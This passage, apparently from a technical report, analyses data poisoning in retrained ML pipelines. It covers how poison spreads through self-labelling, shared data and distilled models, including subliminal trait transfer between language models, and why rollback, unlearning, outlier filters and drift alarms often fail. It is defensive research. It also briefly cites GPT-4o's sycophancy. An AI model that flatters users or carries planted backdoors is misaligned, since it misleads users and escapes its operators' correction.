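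#### Rare and frequent attacks

Hu and Duan ask when a defender can guarantee that the model will eventually learn correctly. They describe the attacker by how many rounds are poisoned, how large the changes in each are (the budget), and whether those changes push the data in a consistent direction or average out to zero. They call an attack frequent if it poisons a constant share of all rounds, and rare if the number of poisoned rounds stays fixed however long training continues. They call a budget unlimited if it grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

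| Attacks | Budget | Consistent direction | Can the defender guarantee learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Limited | Yes | Not in general |
| Frequent | Unlimited | Yes or no | Not in general |
| Frequent | Limited | No | Yes |
| Rare | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |

The first row is closest to repeated poisoning, and the one-parameter model explains the result. If the attacker pushes by the same $\Delta$ every round, the error after $T$ rounds is

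$$e_T = \Delta + c^T\,(e_0 - \Delta)$$

where $e_0$ is the error at the start. If $c$ is below 1, the second term fades and the error settles at $\Delta$. If $c$ equals 1, the model ignores the poison but also never learns from clean data, so it keeps its initial error. Letting $c$ vary from round to round doesn't help. Even a small budget is enough, although the final error is then small too.

For rare attacks, the proven upper limit on the squared error is proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned rounds and $T$ is the total number of rounds. The limit is nine times higher with three poisoned rounds than with one for the same $T$, and ten times lower with ten times as many total rounds for the same $K$.

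The guarantee relies on the score that Hu and Duan calculate from the last two updates. A single large update could mean either that a poisoned round has pulled a healthy model away or that a clean round has pulled a poisoned one back. The score removes the influence of everything before the last two rounds. It doesn't show which of the two was poisoned, so the method discards both, and the operator usually loses a round of clean data as well after a single attack.

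The proof covers linear models only. It also assumes that the attacker changes only labels, that the data are varied enough to learn from, and that the correct parameters stay the same in every round. The last assumption fails for a spam filter that must keep up with new kinds of spam.

### Labels written by the model itself

People can't label every record, so some pipelines use the current model to label new records, then train the next version on them. This practice, called self-training or pseudo-labelling, can multiply poison without further work by the attacker.

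The poisoned spam filter from the earlier example gets 65% of fake invoices wrong instead of 5%. If it labels 100,000 new messages, about 500 of them will be fake invoices, and it will mark about 325 of those as legitimate, compared with about 25 for a clean filter. Pipelines often keep only the labels that the model is confident about, but this doesn't help if poisoning has made the model confident in the wrong answer.

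The stock of poisoned records from the first illustration can now grow by itself. Let $S_t$ be the stock after round $t$, $a$ the number of new poisoned records that get past the filters each round, $g$ the number of new bad labels that each stored bad record causes per round, and $d$ the share of the stock that expires. Then

$$S_{t+1} = (1 + g - d)\,S_t + a$$

With $a = 10$, $g = 0.3$ and $d = 0.1$, the stock grows by a fifth each round, not counting new arrivals, and reaches about 396 after 12 rounds. The table compares this case with some variations, all starting from a stock of zero.

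| Expiry | New bad labels per stored record | Stock after 12 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | Rises by 10 a round |
| After four rounds | 0 | 40 | Stays at 40 |
| 10% a round | 0 | 72 | Levels off at 100 |
| 10% a round | 0.03 | 83 | Levels off near 143 |
| 10% a round | 0.3 | 396 | Keeps accelerating |
| After four rounds | 0.3 | 272 | Keeps accelerating |

If $g > d$, stored poison creates bad labels faster than old ones expire, so the stock keeps growing even after the attacker stops. If $g < d$, the stock levels off at $a/(d-g)$ while the attack continues and shrinks towards zero once it stops.

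In other words, the condition is met when a bad record causes more than one new bad label while it is in the store. In the last row, each bad record stays for four rounds and causes 0.3 bad labels per round, or 1.2 in total, so the stock grows even though every record expires. Shortening the limit to three rounds would lower the total to 0.9 and stop the acceleration.

The fourth row shows the result if a filter also catches 90% of the labels the model writes. The filter would have to check labels in a different way from the model, since a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

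No published study appears to have measured $g$ in a working pipeline, and 0.3 is only an example. $g$ is unlikely to stay constant. The model can mislabel only as many fake invoices as arrive, so growth must eventually slow. $g$ may also be close to zero for a backdoor, because the model assigns normal labels to any record without the trigger.

Some indirect evidence comes from Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the method behind the two-classes-at-a-time results in the table from Pawlak and colleagues. LwF trains the model partly on the previous version's answers to the new pictures. When Pawlak and colleagues made those answers count ten times as much in training, the relative loss from poisoning rose from 3.1% to 7.1% on classes learned earlier, but fell from 12.6% to 7.4% on classes learned later. Relying more on the old model mostly shifted the damage from later classes to earlier ones.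 Guo and colleagues also used LwF and saw ordinary backdoors weaken, which fits the idea that answers to trigger-free pictures carry little of a backdoor. But both studies also carried over the model's weights, so they can't show how much of the poisoning passed through the answers alone.

### Users who react to what the model shows them

A deployed model affects which labels its users provide. Suppose the poisoned filter lets 325 fake invoices into people's inboxes and users report a fifth of them. The pipeline gains 65 correct labels. If it also labels every unreported message as legitimate, it gains 260 incorrect ones. Whether feedback repairs the filter or makes it worse depends largely on how the operator labels unreported messages.

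Wrongly blocked mail is harder to correct because most users never see it, which leaves little in the next training set to contradict the mistake. A recommendation system can reinforce an error in a similar way, because an item it wrongly promotes gets more views, and so more clicks, than one it hides.

There is little public evidence for this route. Spammers have tried to use Gmail's feedback button, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggested that users' ratings can help push a model in a bad direction. Neither case shows poisoned feedback passing from one version of a model to the next.

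An attacker who relies on feedback also has to compete with honest users, so rare kinds of content are easier to corrupt. If honest people report 65 fake invoices, a hundred false "not spam" votes could outweigh them, but the same votes would hardly matter for a type of message that gets thousands of reports.

### Data, labels and models shared between organisations

Poison can spread from one training pipeline to another. Many security firms use the same virus-sharing platforms, and many language-model developers use Common Crawl, so a single poisoning campaign can reach many training datasets at once.

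Sharing also weakens the usual check of getting a second opinion. If five security firms train their detectors on one another's verdicts, and one detector learns a false label that the others copy, the first firm sees four confirmations that appear independent. Sharing increases arrivals to the stock, and a record that has expired in one store can return with the next download from another.

Organisations share finished models as well. Guo and colleagues cite more than 600 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2023. A downloaded model usually comes without its training data, so the new owner can't inspect that data for poison. Cui and colleagues tested this situation with an attacker who finished before the user's first round of training, and the backdoor lasted through all the later rounds.

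### Synthetic data and distilled models

Developers increasingly train models on text or pictures that other models generated. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher", and it easily picks up the teacher's ordinary errors too. If a poisoned teacher labels fake invoices as legitimate, the student learns to do the same from the teacher's examples, even though the student's developer never handled a record from the attacker.

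A backdoor is less likely to pass to the next model, because the teacher produces the backdoor behavior only when the trigger appears. A developer who asks the teacher a million ordinary questions will mostly collect ordinary answers. The risk is higher if the questions come from the public, because an attacker can include the trigger in them.

Synthetic data can also cause harm by leaving the poison out. Some continual-learning systems use generative replay, in which a generator produces imitations of old training pictures so that a classifier doesn't forget them. Pawlak and colleagues describe a 2023 attack on this method by Kang, Shi and Zhang. The attacker adds a pattern to the pictures, changing how the classifier labels them. The generator fails to reproduce the pattern, so the imitations lack it, their labels switch, and the classifier forgets more of what it had learned. The damage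 therefore appears only in a later round, when the replay begins.

Generative replay did not reliably remove backdoors either. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the three ordinary backdoors stopped working on an example picture between the second and fourth pair of classes, but the purpose-built ones kept working. The classifier's weights also carried over from stage to stage, so the backdoors could have passed through the weights, the generated pictures or both.

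A model can pass on a trait through data it generates, even when no reader could find the trait in that data. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that did not fit the required format and trained a student model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, although the training data contained no reference to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

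These experiments tested how traits pass between models, not attacks on a retraining pipeline, where an attacker would first have to corrupt the teacher. But a pipeline that uses its current model to write training data for the next version often meets the main condition, because both versions usually come from the same base model. Filtering that data for suspicious content may therefore not be enough, and the operator would also need to know which model wrote each record.

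## Why do retraining and rollback often leave the poison in place?

When accuracy falls, many pipelines retrain the model on the newest records, as the Sichuan hospital's protocol does. Google Cloud and Snowflake both list a fall in performance among the triggers for retraining, and the example pipeline in TensorFlow's *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes* (2021) also uses a preset threshold to decide whether to retrain. This makes sense when the world has changed since the model was trained, but if poisoned records caused the fall, the pipeline trains the model on those records.

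False labels can set off the alarm while the filter is still sound. Suppose the spam filter correctly classifies 95% of 10,000 new messages. An attacker's accounts then report 300 of them, all from one family of scams, as "not spam". The filter now appears to be wrong about most of the 300, and measured accuracy drops to about 92.3%. The pipeline trains a new version on the recent messages, and its predictions match the false labels. Measured accuracy recovers, so the retraining appears to have worked.

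Training only on recent records also concentrates the poison. If a store holds 100,000 records from ten equal rounds, and 300 of the records in each of the last two rounds are poisoned, poison makes up 0.6% of the store but 3% of those two rounds.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a two-stage version of this process. When a drift detector issues a warning, the system starts saving recent records and trains a replacement model on them in the background. If the change becomes large enough, a second signal puts the replacement into service. An attacker who causes the warning therefore also supplies some of the replacement's training data.

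### Telling drift from poisoning

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), published guidance on protecting AI data. According to CPO Magazine and the summary in *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, the guidance treats gradual change as a sign of normal drift and abrupt change as a possible sign of poisoning. This distinction may help against a crude attack, but an operator who relied on it would mistake repeated poisoning for drift and retrain on the attacker's records. Natural drift can also be abrupt, as when a sensor breaks.

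The records may not show whether a change is genuine or caused by poisoning. Korycki and Krawczyk call a change "real" drift if it affects $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ for input $x$. If users start to welcome newsletters that they used to report, the share of newsletters labelled "not spam" rises. It rises in the same way if fake accounts vote for the newsletters instead. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot tell these two cases apart. They propose a detector that learns to discount corrupted records, and they report that it is highly robust, but no detector can separate false votes from genuine ones if the two look identical.

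An operator therefore needs evidence from outside the suspect records:

| Evidence | Natural drift | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reviewers relabel a random sample of recent records | They confirm most of the stored labels | They reject more labels than usual |
| The operator checks who supplied the records behind the change | Many unconnected users | Often a small or connected group of accounts |
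| The operator trains one candidate with the recent records and one without, then tests both on new data with trusted labels | The candidate with the recent records does better | The candidate with the recent records does worse |

Suppose reviewers normally disagree with 1% of labels. In a sample of 500, they would reject about five, and would reject 12 or more by chance only about once in 200 samples. If 3% of the recent records have false labels, the reviewers would reject about 20. If only 0.1% do, the sample would contain a poisoned record only about two times in five, so relabelling would be of little use.

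Relabelling also fails if the attacker changes the content of records but leaves their labels correct, and comparing two candidates misses a backdoor if the test data doesn't contain its trigger. Drift and poisoning can also happen together. Recent records may make the filter better at classifying most mail but worse at catching fake invoices, so the candidate trained with them could still have higher overall accuracy.

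### Rolling back the model but not the data

Rollback means putting an earlier version of the model back into service. Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide recommends monitoring live performance so that an operator can roll back when it deviates from expectations. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* advises operators to keep versions of both the training data and the models, and to be ready to return to a "known good" model. But restoring a model leaves any poisoned data in the training store, and an operator may not know which versions are good.

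Suppose a pipeline collects 10,000 records in every round and trains each version on everything collected so far. An attacker gets 50 poisoned records into each round from round 3 on. In round 9, a customer complains about a fake invoice, and the operator discovers the fault. By then, 350 of the 90,000 stored records are poisoned.

| What the operator kept | Best version to restore | Poisoned records in its training data | Poisoned records in version 10's training data |
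|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 7 to 9 | 7 | 250 | 400 |
| All versions | 2 | None | 400 |
| All versions, and the data sorted by round | 2 | None | None, if the operator leaves out everything since round 3 |

An operator who kept only the last three versions has no clean model to restore. One who kept version 2 can restore it and remove the fault immediately, but version 10 will still be trained on the 350 old poisoned records and 50 new ones. Version 2 also wasn't trained on the last seven rounds of changes in spam. If the operator knows exactly what the fault is, a temporary rule that sends suspected invoices to a person may do less harm than restoring a filter that old.

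The operator also has to work out that the poison arrived in round 3. Versions 3 to 8 all passed their release checks, so passing doesn't make a version "known good". A better method is to run the customer's invoice through every saved version and see which ones fail, but this shows when the fault appeared, which may be after the poison arrived.

Suppose the fault appears only once the training data contain 250 poisoned records. Versions 3 to 6 then handle the invoice correctly, and version 7 is the first to fail. An operator who concludes that the attack began in round 7 will restore version 6 and delete the records from rounds 7 to 9. The 200 poisoned records from rounds 3 to 6 stay in the store, and one more poisoned round brings the total back to 250.

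Rollback worked for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o because one update introduced the fault and the company noticed it within days. In a slow attack, the operator has no such obvious version to restore.

Cleaning the data without restoring an old model can fail as well, because a fine-tuned version inherits its predecessor's faults.

### What a full recovery requires

To recover fully from the attack in the example, the operator would have to:

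1. stop automatic retraining and block the source of the poison, if it is known;
2. find the poisoned records from round 3 onwards and remove them;
3. remove or relabel everything that versions 3 to 9 labelled or generated;
4. train again from version 2 or from scratch, using only the records that remain;
5. test the new version on the fake invoices that revealed the fault, as well as on ordinary mail.

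The third step can remove far more than the attacker put in. Suppose versions 3 to 9 each labelled 10,000 further messages for later training, and each was as bad at catching fake invoices as the poisoned filter in the earlier example. Together they would mislabel about 230 fake invoices among the 70,000 messages. Unless the operator can identify those errors, it has to check all 70,000 labels. Version 2 could relabel the messages, but it would make mistakes on newer kinds of spam. The operator also needs lineage records that show which version produced each label.

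If the operator can't find the poisoned records, the alternative is to discard every record from rounds 3 to 9. This removes 70,000 records to get rid of 350 poisoned ones, and it works only if the operator is right about when the poisoning began.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to its records

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that starts from a single wrong answer and searches for the training records that caused it. The system needs the misclassified input, the wrong label, the model and all of the training data.

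The system estimates how each record affects the model's parameters and sorts the records into two clusters accordingly. It then adjusts the model so that it approximately forgets one cluster, and checks the wrong answer again. Let $x_a$ be the misclassified input, $y_a$ the wrong label, $F$ the original model and $F^-$ the model after forgetting. The loss $\ell$ is low when a model is confident in $y_a$. The system treats the forgotten cluster as innocent if

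$$\ell(F^-(x_a),\, y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a),\, y_a)$$

or, in other words, if the model is at least as sure of the wrong answer without those records. It sets the innocent cluster aside and splits the rest again, until it can't rule out any more records.

In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the model's loss on the wrong label was 0.09 at first, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster, and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 91%, 98% and 0.1% for that label, so the two kinds of cluster were easy to tell apart.

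Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. At least 98.4% of the records the system flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. On a single graphics processor, tracing one wrong answer took two minutes for a set of 762 photographs and about three and a half hours for 2.6 million. In the CIFAR-10 test, with 5,000 poisoned pictures among 50,000, the system would miss about 55 poisoned pictures and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones.

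The poisoned records that the system misses may not matter much. In a test that used a pair of glasses as the trigger, Shan and colleagues removed only the poisoned photographs that the system had missed and repeated the attack. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. Attempts to disguise the poison from the system mostly weakened the attack. In one test, the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 28%, while the system's precision was still about 96%.

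Examining records in groups seems important because poisoned records act in combination and each one has little effect alone. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each record separately, scored below 69% on both measures for CIFAR-10. On a set of 1.3 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) nevertheless builds on influence functions to find poison before removing its effects.

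These results are good, but a slow attack on a retraining pipeline would be harder to trace. The poison made up 10% of the training data in the main backdoor tests, compared with about 0.4% in the example above. Someone also has to notice a wrong answer first, and the system looks only for the records behind that answer, so a different backdoor planted by a second attacker stays in place.

A pipeline that deletes old records may also delete the evidence of poisoning. If the current version inherited its fault through its weights, a search of the latest training data would not find the poisoned records. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for federated learning that traces the participants who sent malicious changes rather than individual records.

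### Can a model unlearn the poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data. If it worked, it would be a convenient remedy for poisoning, because it is meant to take much less computation than retraining.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and found that none matched retraining from scratch on both accuracy and removal of the poison. The conditions were favourable, because each method had a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The tests used GPT-2, a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, and an image classifier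 trained on CIFAR-10. In the tests with targeted poisoning and backdoors, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

The methods did better in some tests than the paper's title suggests. The next table shows the image classifier's accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
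| SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its old answers on the listed records | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Reversing the training steps for the listed records | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Retraining from scratch without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training, the simplest of the methods, recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy, but it typically failed to remove targeted poisoning, even when accuracy was good. An operator who judged the repair by accuracy would think it had succeeded. Reversing the training steps reduced the model to random guessing in this test. It helped against targeted poisoning of the same kind of image classifier, but it did not help GPT-2 in the same way.

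Most of the methods also passed a common test of unlearning, but the result was misleading. The test checks whether the model's error on a deleted record is suspiciously low, which would suggest that the record still influences the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test, in which they added faint random noise to some training records and looked for traces of it in the model after unlearning. None of the methods removed the traces completely.

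Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more training than the budget allows. Poisoned records also move the parameters in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so further training on it doesn't move them back. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple linear models, and the second may not hold for every attack, since some ordinary backdoors fade under clean fine-tuning.

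#### When the list of poisoned records is incomplete

An operator will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned data, and without one even full retraining can fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in an image classifier with 500 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, then retrained it from scratch after removing different shares of the poison. Retraining brought no improvement until they had removed 80% of the poisoned pictures. About 100 remaining pictures were enough to keep the backdoor working.

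Retraining did better against false labels. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog pictures, the classifier improved steadily as they removed more of the false labels. Partial cleaning is worthwhile against some attacks, but an operator who finds half of the records that create a backdoor may fully retrain the model and gain nothing.

The unlearning method Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned pictures had been identified. It shrinks parameters that matter far more to the identified records than to the rest of the data, which works if a backdoor depends on a few parameters. SSD did not undo the effect of the swapped cat and dog labels, which was spread more widely, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's ordinary accuracy by about nine points in the backdoor tests. Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified SSD in *Potion*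 and reduced the average loss of accuracy in their own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

#### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly accepted these findings. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also assumes a complete list of poisoned records, found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not 5,000. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites the failures reported by Pawelczyk and colleagues and proposes a method specifically for backdoors. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the warning that retraining is not a reliable standard while unidentified poison remains. No reply from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a single method that removes every main type of poisoning.

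Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that poisoned data can slow unlearning down, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the operator grants a request to delete certain records. Operators should therefore retest a model after unlearning, even if the deletion request looked routine.

### When is full retraining affordable?

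Computation is rarely the obstacle to retraining a small model. The Sichuan hospital's classifier learned from 1,766 isolates, so retraining it from scratch should take little computation. Any pipeline that already trains from scratch every round can recover with roughly the computation of one ordinary round, plus the work of finding and replacing the bad records.

A clean old version saves more time when the pipeline fine-tunes. Fine-tuning the image classifier mentioned earlier takes an hour per round, so an operator who still has version 2 and the cleaned data can repeat rounds 3 to 9 in about seven hours. Without version 2, the operator needs more than six days to train from scratch.

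Poisoning is hard to remove from large language models because retraining them is expensive. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even 10% of the original computation is a significant expense for a large model, and full retraining takes about ten times as much. A developer is most likely to retrain when a new model is due anyway, and can then leave the suspect documents out. Until then, the developer can block known triggers, restrict what the model is used for, or try an unlearning method and test it against the particular fault. None of these measures removes the poisoned documents from the training store, so the developer still has to find them before training the next model.

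## Do outlier filters, drift alarms and other simple checks do better?

An accuracy threshold tests only the finished model. Other simple checks examine the training records, so in principle they could stop a backdoor that never affects measured accuracy. They work well against careless attackers, but most are poor at detecting small amounts of poisoned data added over many rounds of retraining.

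### Outlier filters

An outlier filter scores each training record by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 5% of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested filters based on five scores:

- the record's distance from the average of its class;
- the same distance, measured only in the direction that separates the two classes;
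- the error on that record of a model trained on all the data;
- the part of the record that doesn't fit the main patterns in the data, as in the network-traffic detector;
- the distance to the record's fifth-nearest neighbour.

Outlier filters remove crude poison well. They stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, mostly because the attacks' designers hadn't considered defences. But when the attacker knew the filters and the clean data, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

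Outlier filters assume that poisoned records lie far from clean ones, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out. A subtle attack breaks this assumption. In a CIFAR-10 test reported in *Witches' Brew* (2020), a filter discarded 500 pictures, of which 248 were poisoned. Random removal would have caught 200. The filter left about 1,750 of the 2,000 poisoned pictures in the training set. Poisoned records can also make one another harder to detect, because a record with several close neighbours doesn't look isolated. If a training store keeps old data, poison from earlier rounds could make similar records that arrive later look ordinary.

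The main drawback of filtering is that it discards clean data. If ten of 10,000 new records are poisoned and the filter discards 5%, at least 490 of the 500 discarded records are clean. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues against fixing the share in advance, since the operator doesn't know how much poison there is. The clean records that are lost are also mostly unusual ones, including the new kinds of mail that a spam filter needs to be trained on.

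An operator can instead compare new records with a small reference set that people have verified, but this works only if the set is clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. A single poisoned picture among 100 made one detector perform worse than a random baseline. People also can't reliably verify that the set is clean. In the same evidence, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered content but correct labels.

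#### Newer tests

Attackers may not need to know the defences. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, trained eight malware detectors on labels from 13 antivirus programs, which stood in for a service like VirusTotal. Their attacker could submit files and see the labels, but knew nothing about the detectors. For each file the attacker wanted misclassified, the poison made up 0.06% of the training data. The detectors misclassified 92% of those files on average, and still 82% with the strongest of six defences. The average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by at most 0.15 points.

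*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave the defender far more help than an operator would normally have. The poison gave language models a hidden preference for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. The attack resembles the owl experiments on subliminal learning, but here the preference also passed between models with different base models. Checks of word frequencies and screening by another language model stopped standard poisoning attacks, but none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped this one. One of these defences used a screening model that was given a full description of the attack, and another had a model rewrite every answer in the dataset.

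The risk is clearest for a developer who downloads a complete fine-tuning dataset from a stranger, because the main datasets in the study were 100% poisoned. The study is weaker evidence about small doses. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. This suggests that clean data would dilute this type of poison. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered for simple backdoors.

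### Drift alarms

Some drift alarms compare recent error rates with older ones and therefore need correct labels. Others compare the inputs themselves, for example with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(x,x') + \operatorname{avg} k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{avg} k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are old records, $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, and $k$ measures how similar two records are. If records are as similar across the two groups as they are within each group, the result is close to zero. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares MMD with two machine-learning methods for deciding when to retrain. Retraining only when a change is detected avoids the unnecessary retraining that a fixed schedule causes when nothing has changed.

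Drift alarms can catch a broken sensor, a new family of malware, or a flood of similar submissions. They are less useful when a few poisoned records arrive among many genuine new ones, because the genuine records dominate the statistics. An alarm based on error rates also misses poison that the current model classifies correctly.

Even when poisoning sets off an alarm, the alarm doesn't show what caused it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists ordinary reasons malware files change: malware writers fix bugs, add functions or adapt a program to another system, and compilers and software libraries get updated. Each of these can shift the same statistics as poisoning. Lowering the alarm threshold would produce more alarms from both poisoning and ordinary changes, without helping to tell them apart.

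#### When the alarm chooses the training data

Some pipelines use drift scores to decide which records to learn from. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a pipeline in which analysts examine the most unusual files, usually 500 a month, and the operator adds them to the next training set. A poisoned file that looks unusual is therefore more likely to be added. The labels in this study were correct, so an analyst who checked only the labels would have had no reason to reject the poisoned files.

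On one dataset, adding 100 poisoned files to more than 22,000 others made the classifier accept 87% to 100% of the malware containing the trigger. But the attacker also had to keep that malware out of the analysts' 500 files, which was harder. Large alterations could make the files stand out, and with some drift detectors, adding more poison reduced the attacker's overall success. Yang, Lie and Papernot argue that this happened because those detectors had limited capacity and, as they learned to tell many poisoned files apart, pushed files with the trigger away from normal software.

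A drift detector can provide some protection even though it doesn't specifically recognise poison. The protection depends on the detector's design, and one built on the classifier's own internal features was much easier to evade. Drift detection also takes analysts' time, since they had to examine about 8% of the month's files in one dataset and 12% in the other.

#### A test that tries to separate poison from drift

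In 2024, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a different measurement for intrusion detectors, which look for malicious network traffic or software. Their method assumes that the model already contains a backdoor. It adds noise to an input many times and measures how much the model's raw score for "malicious" changes:

$$C = 100 \times \left|\frac{m_{\text{noise}} - m_0}{m_0}\right|$$

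where $m_0$ is the original score and $m_{\text{noise}}$ the average score with noise. Noise can damage the trigger, and the model's answer may then flip. An input that is merely new should change less.

The team poisoned 5% of the harmless training examples and left Gmail traffic out of training so that it would look like drift. With moderate noise, scores changed by about 225% for poisoned traffic, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. An earlier detector called DUBIOUS, which flags inputs that respond unusually to noise, made errors on 72% of the samples in its Gmail test.

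The new method's best alarm limit was between 140% and 160%, close to the average for Gmail, so it would probably also flag a fair amount of genuine new traffic. When the team left out the malware Tinba instead of Gmail, it scored like familiar traffic, and the poison was easier to separate. Poison also changed the most in a test on Android apps.

These are preliminary results against one family of attacks. Each traffic input needed 100 noisy copies at every noise level, and each Android app needed 10,000, which is a lot of computation for a system that has to screen traffic as it arrives. The method also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it can't find mislabelled records without one.

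### Rejecting records that lower performance

An operator who cares about harm rather than unusualness can measure it directly. The check called "reject on negative impact" trains the model with and without a record $r$ and compares the two versions on trusted validation data:

$$I(r) = A(T \cup \{r\}) - A(T)$$

$T$ is the existing training set, and $A$ is the accuracy of a model trained on it. The operator discards record $r$ if $I(r)$ is clearly negative. This should work when a few records do a lot of damage, or when the operator tests a whole batch of badly mislabelled records at once.

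Checking how each new record or batch changes test results works poorly when the damage is spread out. Suppose 100 poisoned records together make the spam filter misclassify 30 more fake invoices in a test of 10,000 messages. Each record adds an average of 0.3 errors, but the test can only count whole errors. If all 100 records arrive in one batch, the test shows a net increase of 30 errors. If they arrive over ten rounds, each batch adds only about three. That is hard to distinguish from the effect of clean retraining, which typically raises or lowers the number of errors by about 14 when it changes 200 classifications.

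A backdoor has no measurable impact on validation data that lack the trigger. Even when the data contain the trigger, single poisoned records may appear harmless. Goel and colleagues found that a backdoor kept working until they had removed about 400 of 500 poisoned pictures, so removing any one of the first few hundred would have made no visible difference.

The check is also slow. At one minute per training run, testing 10,000 records separately takes about a week. If the validation data are old, the check may reject useful records of new kinds of spam.

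### Ensembles that vote

An ensemble combines several models. In one common design, the pipeline divides the training store into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. Each record belongs to only one part, so a poisoned record can influence only one model's vote.

This gives a guarantee that none of the other checks offers. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning answer and $n_2$ for the runner-up, each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, so the attacker can't change the answer with fewer than

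$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

poisoned records. With 1,000 models and a vote of 700 to 300, that is 200 records. The limit applies to the whole store, however. An attacker who gets ten records past the filters every round reaches 200 in round 20 if nothing expires. Beyond that point the answer may still be right, but the operator no longer has a guarantee.

Splitting the data among many models leaves each one with much less to learn from. If 100,000 records are divided among 1,000 models, each model gets only 100 examples, which may be far too few for a difficult task. Smaller ensembles are more practical but provide weaker protection.

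Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, tried to improve on dividing training records among models at random. Their method scores each record's risk of being poisoned, using measures similar to those of outlier filters. It then sends the riskiest records to a single model, which the others can outvote. The attacker in their tests changed between 2% and 11% of the training labels to lower recall.

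On a spam dataset, the best risk-based ensemble raised recall by an average of 0.02 over an undefended model, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary ensemble. Both gains are small, given that poisoning had cut recall from 0.918 to an average of 0.804. With 5% poison or less, the risk-based ensembles lowered recall by an average of 0.005 compared with no defence, while at 6% or more they raised it by 0.031. An attacker who used small doses would therefore stay in the range where the method didn't help.

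The second dataset, which describes molecules, was too small and unevenly distributed for the approach. Even when the researchers gave the system the exact list of poisoned records, the ensemble's recall was 0.722, against 0.793 for the undefended model. They also tuned the risk scores separately for each attack, which requires knowledge that a real defender might not have. In the timing tests, the full method took about six seconds and training one ordinary model took less than a tenth of a second, a difference that hardly matters for a small spam filter retrained once a week.

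### An ensemble as a filter for malware

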